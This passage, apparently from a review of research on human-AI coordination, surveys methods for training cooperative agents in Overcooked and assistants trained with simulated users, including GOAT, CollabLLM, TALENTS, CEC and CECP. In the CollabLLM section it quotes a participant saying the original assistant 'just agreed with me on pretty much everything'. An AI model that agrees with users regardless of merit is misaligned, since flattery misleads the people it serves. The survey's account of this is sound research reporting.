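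Steering cannot supply behaviour that the model never learned. Cooks in Multi-strategy Counter can use onions or tomatoes, and the wrong ingredient can ruin a soup. CoMeDi's partners never learned to use tomatoes there. Liang and colleagues explain that an onion cook and a tomato cook playing together can leave the kitchen in a state from which they cannot recover, so CoMeDi's training disfavours a population containing both. Mixed play, which is meant to guard against sabotage, probably excluded the tomato cooks' good convention because a new tomato cook would have to take over pots that an onion cook had started filling.

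The GAMMA model built from this population never used tomatoes either. Training the decoder makes actions that appear in the recordings more likely and other actions less likely. If no recorded player picks up a tomato, the decoder learns to avoid doing so whatever the value of *z*. Moving the centre of the draws can't add the behaviour, because it only selects different points from the same latent space. Further training on human games with tomatoes in them could add it, because that changes the decoder.

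### GOAT: searching for partners the cooperator handles badly

Random draws also waste practice, since many of them produce partners the cooperator can already work with. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, replace the random draw with a search. Their method, Generative Online Adversarial Training (GOAT), adds a small network called the adversary, which chooses the *z* for each partner. The partner then plays one game with its own copy and one with the cooperator. The adversary learns to increase the difference between the two scores, which the paper calls regret:

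regret = S(*b*_z, *b*_z) − S(*a*, *b*_z).

The cooperator learns to reduce it by scoring higher with that partner. The next table uses invented numbers for the ring to show why the adversary doesn't simply look for the lowest score.

| Partner | Soups with its own copy | Soups with a cooperator that always walks clockwise | Regret | Soups with a cooperator that waits and follows | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
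| Walks clockwise | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Walks anticlockwise | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Stands in front of the serving area | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary rewarded for low scores could keep choosing the cook at the serving area, since no cooperator can deliver anything past it. An adversary rewarded for regret does best by choosing the anticlockwise cook, but only until the cooperator learns to follow it. The adversary then has to choose a different partner. Chaudhary and colleagues saw both patterns in Multi-strategy Counter. An adversary trained to minimise the score settled mostly on one region of the latent space, where one partner stood still in a corner. The adversary trained on regret moved from region to region, and its cooperator scored higher with a human proxy.

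Regret alone would not prevent sabotage, since a partner that cooks only with its own copy produces very high regret. GOAT therefore freezes the decoder, so the adversary can choose which partner appears but cannot change how any partner behaves. Each partner still acts like the players in the recorded games, who were trying to make soup. GOAT also keeps *z* within fixed limits, because the decoder behaves unpredictably far from the recorded codes.

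This makes partners plausible only in a limited sense. Freezing the model doesn't exclude useless partners, since the motionless cook in the corner also came from a frozen model. The model could also reproduce any saboteurs in the recorded population. GOAT's *Overcooked* model learned from games between MEP agents, not from human recordings, so its partners resemble those agents and may not resemble people.

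Its measure of regret also overlooks some useful partners. A cook that only loads pots scores zero when paired with a copy of itself, because neither serves the soup. Regret is measured against that score, so it can never rise above zero, however badly the cooperator does. The adversary therefore gains nothing by choosing this cook, even though a cooperator that served the soup could do very well with it. Rahman and colleagues' Best-Response Diversity avoids this problem by training a teammate to suit each partner.

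With a human proxy, GOAT improved faster than FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and GAMMA and finished higher in both Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. The researchers also tested it in a one-move game where several combinations of choices earn rewards, some larger than others. Self-play, MEP and Trajectory Diversity missed some of these combinations, while GOAT found them all and preferred those with larger rewards. But its model had learned from a CoMeDi population that had already found them all. In a related test with four CoMeDi policies, the model reproduced only those four everywhere the researchers looked in its latent space. This supports the claim that a frozen model stays close to its data, but counts against the claim that such models invent new partners.

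### Chat assistants trained with simulated users

Developers of language-model assistants face a similar shortage of human partners, and many train with another language model that plays the user. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) designed *CollabLLM* to train assistants to ask what a user needs instead of answering a vague request at once. Training usually rewards each reply by itself, so a question gets little reward even if it leads to a better answer two replies later. CollabLLM continues the conversation with a simulated user after each candidate reply and rewards the reply according to how well these continuations go. The main version simulates two turns ahead and averages three continuations. The reward combines task success with a language model's rating of how engaging the assistant was, and subtracts a penalty for length.

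GPT-4o-mini played the user in writing, coding and mathematics tasks. For the writing task, the researchers instructed it to begin with vague requests, mention preferences and make occasional mistakes. Every simulated writer received the same instructions, and only the task and the goal changed. The paper describes these users as diverse, but the researchers did not build a population of different users.

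In simulation, CollabLLM improved task performance by an average of 18.5% over the better of two baselines, the original assistant and the same assistant told to ask questions. Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of the three assistants. Compared with the original assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. One person complained that the original assistant "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". The trial compared CollabLLM only with assistants that had not been trained with simulated users, so it cannot show whether different simulated users would have helped more or less.

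Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant with the same rewards and changed only the simulated user. In three versions, the simulated user was a language model told to play a user. The first was given a single general instruction, the second started from a real person's opening message, and the third had a randomly chosen personality, such as an impatient user. For the fourth version, they trained the language model on messages that people had written to chatbots. This is also behaviour cloning, but it uses far more data than anyone has for a kitchen task, and each conversation has a stated goal that partly fills the role of *z*.

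The table shows two tests. WildBench uses real conversations, and language models judge the assistant's final reply. The other test pairs each assistant with a new simulated user, cloned from later human conversations, and scores the assistant out of 100.

| Simulated user in training | Wins against the original assistant on WildBench | Score with the new simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play, one instruction | 55.4% | 73.0 |
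| Role-play from a real opening message | 59.9% | 74.7 |
| Role-play with varied personalities | 61.3% | 76.8 |
| Trained on human messages | 68.4% | 82.8 |

Giving the simulated user varied personalities helped, but training it on human messages helped more. Using a larger language model for the simulated user brought no significant gain with role-play, but it raised the win rate on WildBench to 75% when the simulator was trained on human messages. Both tests somewhat favour that simulator, because WildBench comes from the same collection of conversations as its training messages, and the new simulated user in the other test was also trained to imitate human messages.

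The trial with people does not have that bias. Each of the 283 participants had a writing conversation of at least five turns, and at each turn chose between replies from two assistants. They chose the assistant trained with human messages over the original 58.1% of the time, and over the one trained with the single role-play instruction 57.3% of the time. They chose the role-play assistant over the original 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

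This last result seems to conflict with CollabLLM's success, since its simulated users were also role-players. The studies used different assistants and rewards, and CollabLLM's participants rated one assistant instead of choosing between two. Any of these differences might explain the conflict. Suh and colleagues did not have people test the assistant trained with varied personalities, so their trial supports learning from human messages but doesn't show whether people would notice the benefit of varying the simulated users.

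## How an agent adjusts to its partner during play

Suppose a soup is nearly ready and the agent's partner is standing empty-handed beside the dishes. Some partners always serve the soup at this point and others never do, but the two kinds look the same. An agent that has trained with both could fetch a dish every time, which wastes a trip when the partner serves but gets the soup delivered when the partner doesn't. Or it could remember who served the last soup and act on that.

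Training with a varied population can produce an agent that follows one policy that does tolerably with everyone, such as always fetching the dish. It can also produce an agent that uses its memory of earlier play to identify its partner and change its behaviour to suit. You can't tell which from a good average score.

### How to tell the two apart

One way to test whether an agent adjusts is to change its partner halfway through a game. In the invented example below, an agent delivers three soups per quarter of the game with the right response to its partner, one with the wrong response, and two with a compromise that works equally well with any partner. An agent that identifies its partner takes a quarter of the game to do so and plays the compromise until then.

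| Agent | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter, new partner | Fourth quarter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the compromise | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Identifies the first partner and never reconsiders | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Keeps updating | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

An agent that keeps adjusting to its partner does badly just after the partner is switched, then recovers. An agent that plays one compromise strategy with every partner shows no such dip, because its play never depended on who the partner was. Output in a kitchen game also changes for other reasons, such as the pots being empty at the start, so the experimenter needs games without a switch for comparison.

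A more direct test is to put the agent in identical kitchen situations after it has played with each kind of partner. If its next moves are the same, it isn't using what it saw earlier. Experimenters can also compare the agent with one that has no memory, or check whether a simple program can identify the partner's type from the agent's internal state. Success in that last check doesn't show that the agent acts on the information.

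An agent can follow its partner without identifying it. In the ring-shaped kitchen, for example, it can follow the other cook's direction without remembering anything. Memory matters when the current scene doesn't show what the partner will do next. Such scenes may be rarer in *Overcooked* than they seem, because Knott and colleagues' hand-built cook passed most of their memory tests while remembering almost nothing about its partner.

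### Inference over a list of types

In the older literature on ad hoc teamwork, the agent explicitly calculates what type of partner it has. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy set out a general version of this method, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015). The designer gives the agent a list of types, each of which is a program that takes the history of the game and returns a probability for each of the partner's possible actions. The agent watches its partner, works out how likely each type is, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward given those probabilities.

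The update is Bayes' rule. As *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (2019) gives it, the belief in a type θ after the partner's actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ is proportional to

P(θ) × π(*a*₁ | θ) × π(*a*₂ | θ) × … × π(*a*ₜ | θ),

where P(θ) is the belief before play begins and π(*a* | θ) is the probability that a partner of type θ would take action *a* at that point. Dividing by the sum over all types makes the beliefs add up to 1.

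Suppose there are two types of cook in the ring. At each move, type A goes clockwise with probability 0.9 and type B with probability 0.2. The agent starts by assigning each type a probability of 0.5.

| Moves seen so far | Probability if type A | Probability if type B | Belief in type A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| One clockwise | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Two clockwise | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
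| Two clockwise, one anticlockwise | 0.081 | 0.032 | 0.72 |

The agent's best choice depends on how many soups each option would earn as well as on its beliefs about the partner. Suppose committing to clockwise earns ten soups with type A and none with type B, while waiting to see what the partner does earns nine with either. After the partner makes one clockwise move, committing would earn 8.2 soups on average, so the agent should wait. A second clockwise move raises that average to 9.5, so the agent should commit. If the partner then goes anticlockwise, the average drops to 7.2 and the agent should go back to waiting.

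Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, found that an agent's starting beliefs about its partner can significantly affect long-term reward, and that the size of the effect depends on how far ahead the agent plans.

### A partner who is not on the list

The calculation compares the types only with one another. Suppose a person goes clockwise half the time, which fits neither type. After 20 moves, ten each way, the agent's belief in type B is 99.7%, and more moves in the same proportion would raise it further. Type B is a poor match, since it would go clockwise only a fifth of the time, but type A is a worse one. The agent now expects an anticlockwise move with 80% probability, but the person makes one only half the time.

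A designer could add a third type that goes either way with equal probability. In this case, the agent would come to believe with about 99% probability that its partner is that type. But there would always be other kinds of people to add, such as those who change their minds.

Another remedy is to check how well the favoured type fits the partner's moves, without comparing it to the other types. A real type B cook would make ten or more clockwise moves out of 20 only about once in 400 games, so the agent has good reason to doubt that its partner is type B, even though no other listed type fits better. Albrecht and colleagues developed a statistical test that does this during play. The test can reveal that the agent's list is wrong, but the agent still needs a sensible way to act, such as a compromise policy.

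An agent can also misjudge a partner who reacts to it. Suppose a person goes whichever way the agent goes. The agent guesses clockwise, the person follows, and the agent concludes that the person is type A. It never finds out whether anticlockwise would have been faster. A designer can add "copies the agent" to the list of types, because a type can depend on the whole history. But the agent still has to try going the other way to tell a copier from a cook who always goes clockwise. Mirsky and colleagues describe a method called MeLIBA, which trains an agent to take actions that reveal the partner's type. With a human partner, these experiments also take up the person's time.

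*Making Friends on the Fly*, by Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, tested how well the general idea works with partners that nobody had designed to fit the list. Their method, PLASTIC, builds its list from teams the agent has already played with. One version, PLASTIC-Model, learns a model of each earlier team's behaviour and uses these models to plan the agent's moves. The other, PLASTIC-Policy, learns a policy for playing with each earlier team and chooses among these policies during play.

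PLASTIC-Policy doesn't need to see its teammates' actions. In its records of each earlier team, it finds the situation most like the one a moment ago and compares what followed with what has just happened. The closer the match, the more probability it gives that team. It then plays the policy for the most likely team, as *Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates* (2022) explains. In the ring example, a rule like this would commit to clockwise after a single move, which would yield 0.8 fewer soups on average than hanging back.

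The researchers tested PLASTIC with more than 40 unfamiliar teams in a pursuit game, where several predators have to surround their prey, and with seven in simulated robot soccer. Independent developers had written the teams, and the researchers did nothing to make the unfamiliar teams resemble those PLASTIC had already played with. PLASTIC still found similarities it could use and adapted quickly. This is encouraging, but programs written for one task may resemble each other more than people do, and a person can change approach mid-game.

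### Recurrent policies that learn to identify partners

Listing partner types becomes impractical when partners can differ in many ways. *RecBayes* (2025) still uses a list, but trains a recurrent network to estimate the probability of each known team and task from what the agent has seen. An ordinary recurrent cooperator has no list. Its training rewards only the score, so it will learn to identify partners only if doing so raises the score.

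Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, investigated when this happens. The agent's partners had two jobs, loading the pots and serving soup, and differed in how quickly they could do each. One partner might act at every step when loading but only at every ninth when serving. The agent could not see these speeds directly. Unlike agents in the standard game, it had an extra action that told the partner which job to do.

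The recurrent agent that trained with varied partners outscored both a memoryless network and a recurrent agent that trained with a single partner. It also tended to give partners the job they were faster at. To see what the agent remembered, the researchers trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the partner's speeds from the agent's internal state. The probes did no better than chance at the start of a game but improved as the game went on.

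In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent with partners that sometimes changed during a game. They tested it with a partner that was fast at loading and slow at serving, and reversed those speeds halfway through. Soup production recovered after the switch, and the agent moved the partner from mostly loading to mostly serving. This is strong evidence that the agent identifies what its partner is good at, since a single compromise strategy for all partners would not explain the reassignment.

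The probe results are weaker evidence, because probes could also read partner speeds, though less accurately, from the agent that had trained with a single partner and so had never needed to tell partners apart. An internal state that only tracks how much soup has been made would still reveal something about how fast the partner works. The researchers also analysed only the best of the five agents they trained in each kitchen, so their findings may not apply to typical runs.

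The agent did not always learn to identify its partner's abilities. When it could not choose its partner's job, the probes did much worse, even worse than with the single-partner agent. When the agent was too fast, it learned a policy that ignored the partner's abilities, presumably because it could do well without much help. Agents slower than the chosen speed had trouble learning to play at all.

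These conditions matter for training with varied partners in general. In most *Overcooked* studies, the agent can't give its partner orders, so one of the pressures that led the agent here to identify its partner is missing. Conventions may create another such pressure, since an agent in the ring loses soups if it misjudges the other cook's direction. But that direction is often visible, and Mon-Williams and colleagues varied speed, not convention. Their agent also used what it had learned about its partner to direct that partner, so this knowledge is useful for leading as well as following.

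In a last experiment, the agent could see only its own square and any object it was carrying. Its partners prepared onions and acted randomly to varying degrees. The blind agent that had trained with all of them delivered 9.43 soups per game with new partners, against 5.8 for one that had trained with a single partner and 1.08 for one without memory. The agent could not see its partner, so it must have used what it remembered. However, a blind agent also needs memory to keep track of the task, which probably explains much of the memoryless agent's low score.

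### TALENTS: strategy clusters and a belief that can change

Team Adaptation via Latent No-Regret Strategies (TALENTS) combines a learned list of types with explicit updating. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) begins much as GAMMA does, by training a variational autoencoder on games between simulated partners to encode players' styles.

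A standard algorithm then sorts the recorded styles into clusters of nearby points, and a measure of how well separated the clusters are determines how many to use. Each cluster serves as a type. The cooperator trains with partners generated from the clusters and, unlike GAMMA's cooperator, is given the cluster its partner came from. This information raises or lowers the agent's preference for each action, so it can learn to play differently with each cluster.

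Nobody tells the agent the cluster when it meets a stranger. At every step, each cluster predicts the partner's next action, and the agent adjusts the cluster's weight according to how well it did:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−η × loss), where the loss is −log of the probability the cluster gave to the partner's actual action.

The agent then plays as it learned to play with the cluster that has the highest weight. If the learning rate η is 1, this update is Bayes' rule, because exp(log *p*) = *p*. The agent then adjusts slowly when a partner changes behaviour. For example, if the partner in the ring makes 20 clockwise moves and then changes direction for good, the agent's belief in type A is so strong that it needs 15 anticlockwise moves in a row before it favours type B.

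TALENTS avoids this with a rule called fixed share. After each update, every cluster gives up a small fraction α of its weight, and the *K* clusters divide the total equally:

final weight = (1 − α) × new weight + α/*K*.

No weight can now fall below α/*K*. With two types and α = 0.1, the agent in the example favours type B after only two anticlockwise moves. But it can also switch between types too easily. A type A cook will make any given pair of moves both anticlockwise one time in a hundred, and that would be enough for the agent to wrongly favour type B.

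Li, Shi and colleagues tested the method in a harder version of *Overcooked* with two recipes, three cooking stations and orders that expire. The test partners were 12 new agents, each trained with its own mix of extra rewards, such as rewards for boiling rice or washing dishes. The table gives average scores. In the last row, a single best response to the training population plays without any information about its partner's type.

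| Cooperator | Open | Hallway | Forced Coordination | Ring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TALENTS | 461 | 688 | 28 | 547 | 431 |
| GAMMA | 418 | 377 | 41 | 454 | 323 |
| Best response to the population | 387 | 232 | 70 | 90 | 195 |

TALENTS did best in three kitchens and worst in Forced Coordination. The researchers suspect that agents do well in Forced Coordination by sticking precisely to their role, whereas TALENTS and GAMMA prepare for a wide range of partners, including unhelpful ones. Another possibility is that identifying the partner helps little there, because each cook can do only one job, while acting on a wrong identification still means fewer soups.

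The table does not show how much of the lead comes from identifying partners during play, since TALENTS also differs from GAMMA in its clusters, its autoencoder and how it chooses training partners. A second experiment tested identification more directly by replacing fixed share with the ordinary update, then switching the partner halfway through the game to one with a different strategy. This static version never shifted its belief away from the first partner, and its reward dropped notably in the second half. TALENTS's score therefore depends on what it believes about its partner, as does the score of the agent in the first table that never reconsiders. The experiment does not show how much TALENTS gains from identifying a partner that stays the same. Testing that would require a version that ignores its beliefs or receives a random cluster.

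The paper also claims a guarantee that performance with a truly new partner should be no worse than that of the best response to the closest known strategy. But the algorithm's losses measure how well each cluster predicts the partner's actions, not how many soups the pair makes. The cluster that best predicts a person's moves could still call for a response that suits that person badly, as type B did for the person who went both ways.

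### Two-level agents that switch between skills

Two papers from 2026 build switching between skills into the agent's structure. In both, a manager chooses one of six numbered skills (five in Forced Coordination), and a controller chooses the moves that carry it out. A third component decides when to end the skill so the manager can choose again. The manager is recurrent, so its choice can depend on what the partner has been doing.

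The designers don't say what each skill should be. If training rewards only soup, the skills tend to become the same, and the manager's choice stops mattering. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* prevents this with an extra reward for the controller:

KL(move probabilities under the current skill ‖ average move probabilities over all skills).

Suppose the manager uses two skills equally often in some situation. The extra reward is 0 if both always go clockwise, and 1 (with logarithms to base 2) if one always goes clockwise and the other always anticlockwise. Averaged over skills, this reward is the Jensen-Shannon divergence that Trajectory Diversity uses to make partners differ, applied here to the agent's own skills. It has the same limitation, because it rewards any difference in moves, useful or not. The formula doesn't include the partner, so a skill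 comes to suit a particular partner only if the manager learns that choosing it with that partner produces more soup.

Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, who also wrote the other paper, try to account for the partner in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). Their extra reward is based on comparing situations from many games with different partners. A network turns each situation into a list of numbers, and the reward is high when the lists for situations that arose under the same skill are similar to each other and different from the lists for other skills. The partner's behaviour helps produce each situation, so the comparison indirectly reflects that behaviour.

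Both papers test their agents with a human proxy and with new self-play partners like the 16 used in training. The table gives the average reward over the five standard kitchens. Hierarchical Population Training (HiPT) is an earlier two-level method whose controller gets no extra reward.

| Cooperator | With new self-play partners | With the human proxy |
|---|---|---|
| FCP | 80 | 69 |
| HiPT | 75 | 59 |
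| Action disentanglement | 107 | 90 |
| Partner-aware skill discovery | 103 | 91 |

The two papers report identical scores for FCP and HiPT, so they do not count as independent confirmations. All the methods trained for only ten million steps, which may have put some at a disadvantage.

Neither paper reports an ablation, a test that removes one component to see what it contributed. The nearest substitute is the comparison with HiPT, which did worse than FCP in four of the five kitchens with self-play partners and in all five with the proxy, so two levels alone don't seem to help. The extra rewards may explain the newer methods' lead, but these methods also learn when to end a skill, whereas HiPT ends skills at random. Neither paper reports the simple test of locking the manager into one skill for a whole game. If the score barely fell, that would mean switching skills contributes little to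 it.

To show that the skills respond to partners, the researchers recorded short sessions with a human player in two kitchens. Each skill coincided with a recognisable pattern of movement by the person and a consistent pattern of moves by the agent. However, a cook moves differently when fetching onions than when serving, so skills that only matched stages of the work could produce similar patterns. A test to separate these explanations would need to compare the manager's choices at the same stage of the work with different partners.

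In Ahmad and colleagues' second method, the agent loses 20 points during training whenever its partner delivers a soup, except in Forced Coordination. The paper presents this penalty as a way to encourage complementary roles. But if the penalty is added to the usual 20-point reward for each delivery, the agent gains nothing from soups its partner serves, so it has a reason to serve them itself, even with a person who would rather serve.

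## Varying the task as well as the partner

Nearly all the agents described so far trained in the same kitchen where researchers later tested them. Such an agent can succeed by memorising a route, like walking three squares left and picking up whatever is there. Carroll and colleagues proposed training agents in many kitchens, which would make memorising impractical. The more general habits the agents learned instead might also work with strangers.

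Suppose a program generates ring-shaped kitchens, and one direction is shorter in 80% of them. Two agents trained separately in all of these kitchens would both learn to take the shorter way. In the other 20%, both ways are equally long and each agent follows its own habit, so the two would agree half the time. Overall, they would walk the same way in 90% of kitchens. If each had trained only in a kitchen where both ways were equally long, they would agree 50% of the time.

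In this example, varying the kitchen removes a convention only when the kitchen gives agents a reason to prefer one choice. Otherwise, a habit like "go clockwise" works in every kitchen, and an agent that trains with a copy of itself has no need to drop it.

### From one level to ten thousand

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), McKee, Leibo and colleagues measured the effect of varied environments in four games: *Overcooked*, a traffic game, an apple-harvesting game and capture the flag. They trained agents by self-play on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated levels and tested them on 100 new ones. In every game, the gap between scores on familiar and new levels shrank as the number of training levels grew, and was close to zero by about 1,000. In *Overcooked*, a pair of agents did better in new kitchens when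 either agent had trained in more kitchens.

In a familiar kitchen, pairs scored highest after training in 100 or 1,000 kitchens, not 10,000. Scores generally fell when one cook had trained only in that kitchen, but two such cooks worked together fairly well. This would make sense if an agent that knows only one kitchen depends on a partner with the same routine.

In separate experiments on a single level, McKee and colleagues trained agents in groups of different sizes. Larger groups were more diverse, measured by how often two members would choose different actions in the same situation. They also scored higher in *Overcooked* and capture the flag, with the largest gain from adding a second agent and progressively smaller gains after that. Group size made no difference in the other two games. These experiments varied either the levels or the group size, so they don't show whether the two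 benefits add up.

### Cross-Environment Cooperation

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, asked whether varied kitchens could replace varied partners altogether. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), trains a single agent by self-play in a stream of generated kitchens. If S(*a*, *a*; *m*) is the agent's score with its own copy in kitchen *m*, training maximises

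the average of S(*a*, *a*; *m*) over kitchens *m*.

The generator starts with one of the five standard kitchens and removes everything except the walls. It puts a pot, an onion dispenser, a dish dispenser and a serving area where the cooks can reach them, then adds a second set in the remaining wall space. It places the cooks at random, one on each side if a wall divides the kitchen, and rotates about half the kitchens by 90 degrees. This can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. The generator rejects any that match the standard five, which the team kept for testing, so the tests used new arrangements of objects within familiar walls.

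The team first tried the idea in a small game called Dual Destination. Two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid. They earn 3 points for each step they spend on different green squares and lose 1 point on every step, whether they move or wait. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both agents, so one has to go up and the other down. An agent that responded perfectly to its partner would lose 3 points reaching its square in three steps, then gain a net 2 points on each of the remaining 97, for 191 points out of a possible 200, or 0.955.

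CEC agents averaged 0.931 on the fixed map with partners from other runs, although the researchers had excluded that map from the agents' training. They averaged 0.966 on 100 new maps. Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) agents, which had trained on the fixed map with varied partners, scored lower on it and failed on the new maps.

CEC did much worse when the game had more solutions. In another version, the agents could score on opposite green squares or on opposite pink ones, which gave them four equally good solutions. CEC's score on the fixed map fell to 0.404. It still beat the population-trained agent, which scored 0.251 on the map where it had trained. The drop suggests that separate CEC runs learned different solutions, though the extra solutions may also have made the game harder to learn.

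In *Overcooked*, Jha and colleagues trained every method for 3 billion steps. CEC agents from different runs averaged about 131 points together in the five standard kitchens, more than FCP and the other methods that had trained in those very kitchens. In 100 newly generated kitchens, FCP scored zero every time, as did Efficient End-to-End Training (E3T), a self-play method that makes the partner act partly at random and trains the agent to predict its moves. These agents scored zero because they depended completely on the one kitchen they had trained in. The scores are little evidence about the value of varied partners, since no choice of partners could have taught an agent about kitchens it had never seen.

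Training a CEC agent for another 100 million steps in one standard kitchen raised its cross-play score there but lowered its score in new kitchens. CEC agents also needed a recurrent network for memory. Without one, they never earned a positive score in Dual Destination.

CEC agents might score well together only because every run had settled on the same convention, so the researchers paired each method's agents with those of the other methods. With these partners, CEC did about as well as the population-based agents, so its clear lead came from games with other CEC agents. The researchers also simulated a population in which methods that score well become more common, and the population shifted towards CEC or its fine-tuned version. But once a method is common, its agents are mostly paired with each other, so this simulation can also favour a shared convention.

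Jha and colleagues tried adding partner diversity by combining CEC with E3T, but the average in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They attribute the drop to the extra noise in training, which they think would require a larger network and more time. But E3T's partners differ through random moves, so this result doesn't show what would happen with partners that follow different conventions.

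### Conventions that work on every map

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* tests that combination. Its method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), trains a cooperator with a population of partners in many kitchens. Two of the paper's four authors also worked on CEC.

The clearest evidence for adding partners comes from a foraging game in which two agents move around a grid with two goals and earn a reward only when both reach the same goal and stay there. For some agents, the researchers varied the goal positions during training. They reserved other positions, and some partners, for testing. FCP and ordinary self-play agents, which had trained with the goals in one place, failed when the goals moved. CEC agents handled new positions well with familiar partners but scored lower with new ones. When both the partner and the positions were new, CEC earned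 about half as much as CECP.

Half is roughly what arbitrary habits would produce. Suppose one agent always heads for the more northerly goal and another for the more westerly. Each rule works perfectly on every map when the agent is paired with a copy of itself. When the two agents are paired with each other and the goals are placed at random, their rules pick the same goal half the time. The trained agents may have used other rules, but their drop in score with new partners shows that they still relied on conventions after training on varied maps.

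The researchers found similar habits in kitchens. When self-play agents that had trained in many kitchens carried an onion in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, some preferred to go up, which starts a clockwise trip, and others preferred to go right, which starts an anticlockwise one. The agents had never trained in this kitchen, so these preferences could not have come from memorising it.

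### Training with partners in many kitchens

CECP makes use of these leftover conventions. Its first stage independently trains several CEC agents as partners, each by self-play across generated kitchens. Like FCP, it also keeps early and intermediate checkpoints. In *Overcooked*, the population consists of early, middle and late versions of six agents, or 18 partners in total.

In the second stage, the partners' weights stay frozen while a new cooperator trains with them. Each game combines a partner *b* from the population with a generated kitchen *m*, and training maximises

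the average of S(*a*, *b*; *m*) over partners *b* and kitchens *m*.

The cooperator also has a second task, which is to predict what the game will look like one step later. A recurrent network compresses everything the agent has seen so far into a list of numbers, *z*. One part of the agent uses *z* to choose a move. Another part uses *z* and that move to predict the next state, and training reduces the error

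−log *p*(next state | *z*, the agent's own move).

The next state depends partly on the partner. For example, if the other cook is holding an onion and facing a pot, a correct prediction has to include whether the cook will add the onion to the pot. The agent can therefore predict better if *z* contains information about how its partner behaves, and the part of the agent that chooses moves can use the same information.

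Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores throughout training, so prediction helps. It may not help by modelling the partner, though, because the task also teaches the agent how kitchens work. The researchers say they do not fully understand the mechanism.

When paired with partners from other training runs, CECP scored higher on average than CEC, FCP and three other population-based methods in the five standard kitchens, although it had not trained in any of them. It also beat CEC in 100 new kitchens, where the methods trained in a single kitchen failed. CECP had the highest average score with a human proxy and also led in a trial with 73 people.

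CECP's lead over CEC may not come only from its partners, because CEC had no prediction task. CECP also used more training. If each partner trained for 3 billion steps, as the cooperator did, the whole procedure took about 21 billion steps, compared with 3 billion for a single CEC agent. Jha and colleagues reported that CEC was still improving when they stopped training it at 3 billion steps, so longer training might have narrowed the difference.

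CECP's advantage over the other population-based methods does not seem to come from more varied partners. The researchers measured variety by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is higher when partners choose different actions in the same situation. They also looked for the two most similar partners in each population. The table gives the average divergence over the five standard kitchens and the lowest divergence between any two partners in any kitchen.

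| Method | Average divergence of the population | Divergence of the most similar pair |
|---|---|---|
| CECP | 0.299 | 0.089 |
| FCP | 0.309 | 0.067 |
| Maximum Entropy Population-based training | 0.336 | 0.005 |
| CoMeDi | 0.429 | 0.079 |

CECP's partners were the least varied on average. Its two most similar partners differed slightly more than those of the other methods, because the others had near-duplicates in Asymmetric Advantages or Forced Coordination. In the other three kitchens, CECP's partners were the least varied by both measures. Divergence also counts differences that don't matter to a teammate, so CoMeDi's higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that its partners were more useful for training. Still, CECP's cooperator did best with the least varied partners, which suggests that something else in its training mattered more than partner variety.

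### Does the agent act on its partner's skill?

An agent that predicts its partner well might only be predicting, without changing what it does. The researchers tested both parts of this.

They first trained a simple classifier to predict from *z* whether a CECP agent's partner was an early, middle or late checkpoint. In the example they show, the classifier beat chance throughout the game and improved as the game went on. The same test on a CEC agent's internal state showed no such pattern. The classifier was therefore probably not relying only on how much soup the pair had made, since a CEC agent could track that too.

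The classifier also worked to some extent with people. Participants it labelled as late-stage partners reported the most experience with *Overcooked*, though the relationship was loose.

CECP's predictions of people's movements were less informative. The researchers worked out which way the agent expected its partner to move, and it was right more often than chance. But people often stand still, so if chance means one in five possible movements, an agent could beat it by always predicting no movement. The predictions were also more accurate in games with higher scores. The researchers suggest that skilled people are easier to predict, but pairs that work together smoothly may also follow a more regular routine.

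To find out whether the agent acted on its partner's skill, the researchers recorded 8,000 games with partners from each training stage. They selected situations that the agent had reached more than ten times with every kind of partner, ignoring the first ten steps of each game. They then compared the agent's moves in the same situation. Their measure, mutual information, is

I = ⅓ × the sum over the three stages of KL(moves with that stage ‖ average moves over all stages).

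If the agent moves the same way with every partner, I is zero. Suppose instead that it always goes either up or left, and that it goes up with probability 0.9 when its partner is an early checkpoint, 0.5 with a middle one and 0.1 with a late one. With logarithms to base 2, I is then about 0.35.

In all five kitchens, every CECP agent had a higher average than expected if the partner's stage made no difference, as estimated by shuffling the stage labels 1,000 times. This comparison comes close to the direct test of adjustment, which compares an agent's moves in identical situations. It shows that the effect is real, but with so many games, even a very small effect could be statistically significant.

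In one example from Coordination Ring, the top pot holds two onions, the right pot holds one, and the agent is carrying another. The agent usually drops its onion in the nearer pot, on the right, when its partner is well trained, but tends to walk to the top pot and complete the soup itself when its partner is poorly trained. In Cramped Room, the agent moves out of the way more when its partner is an early checkpoint.

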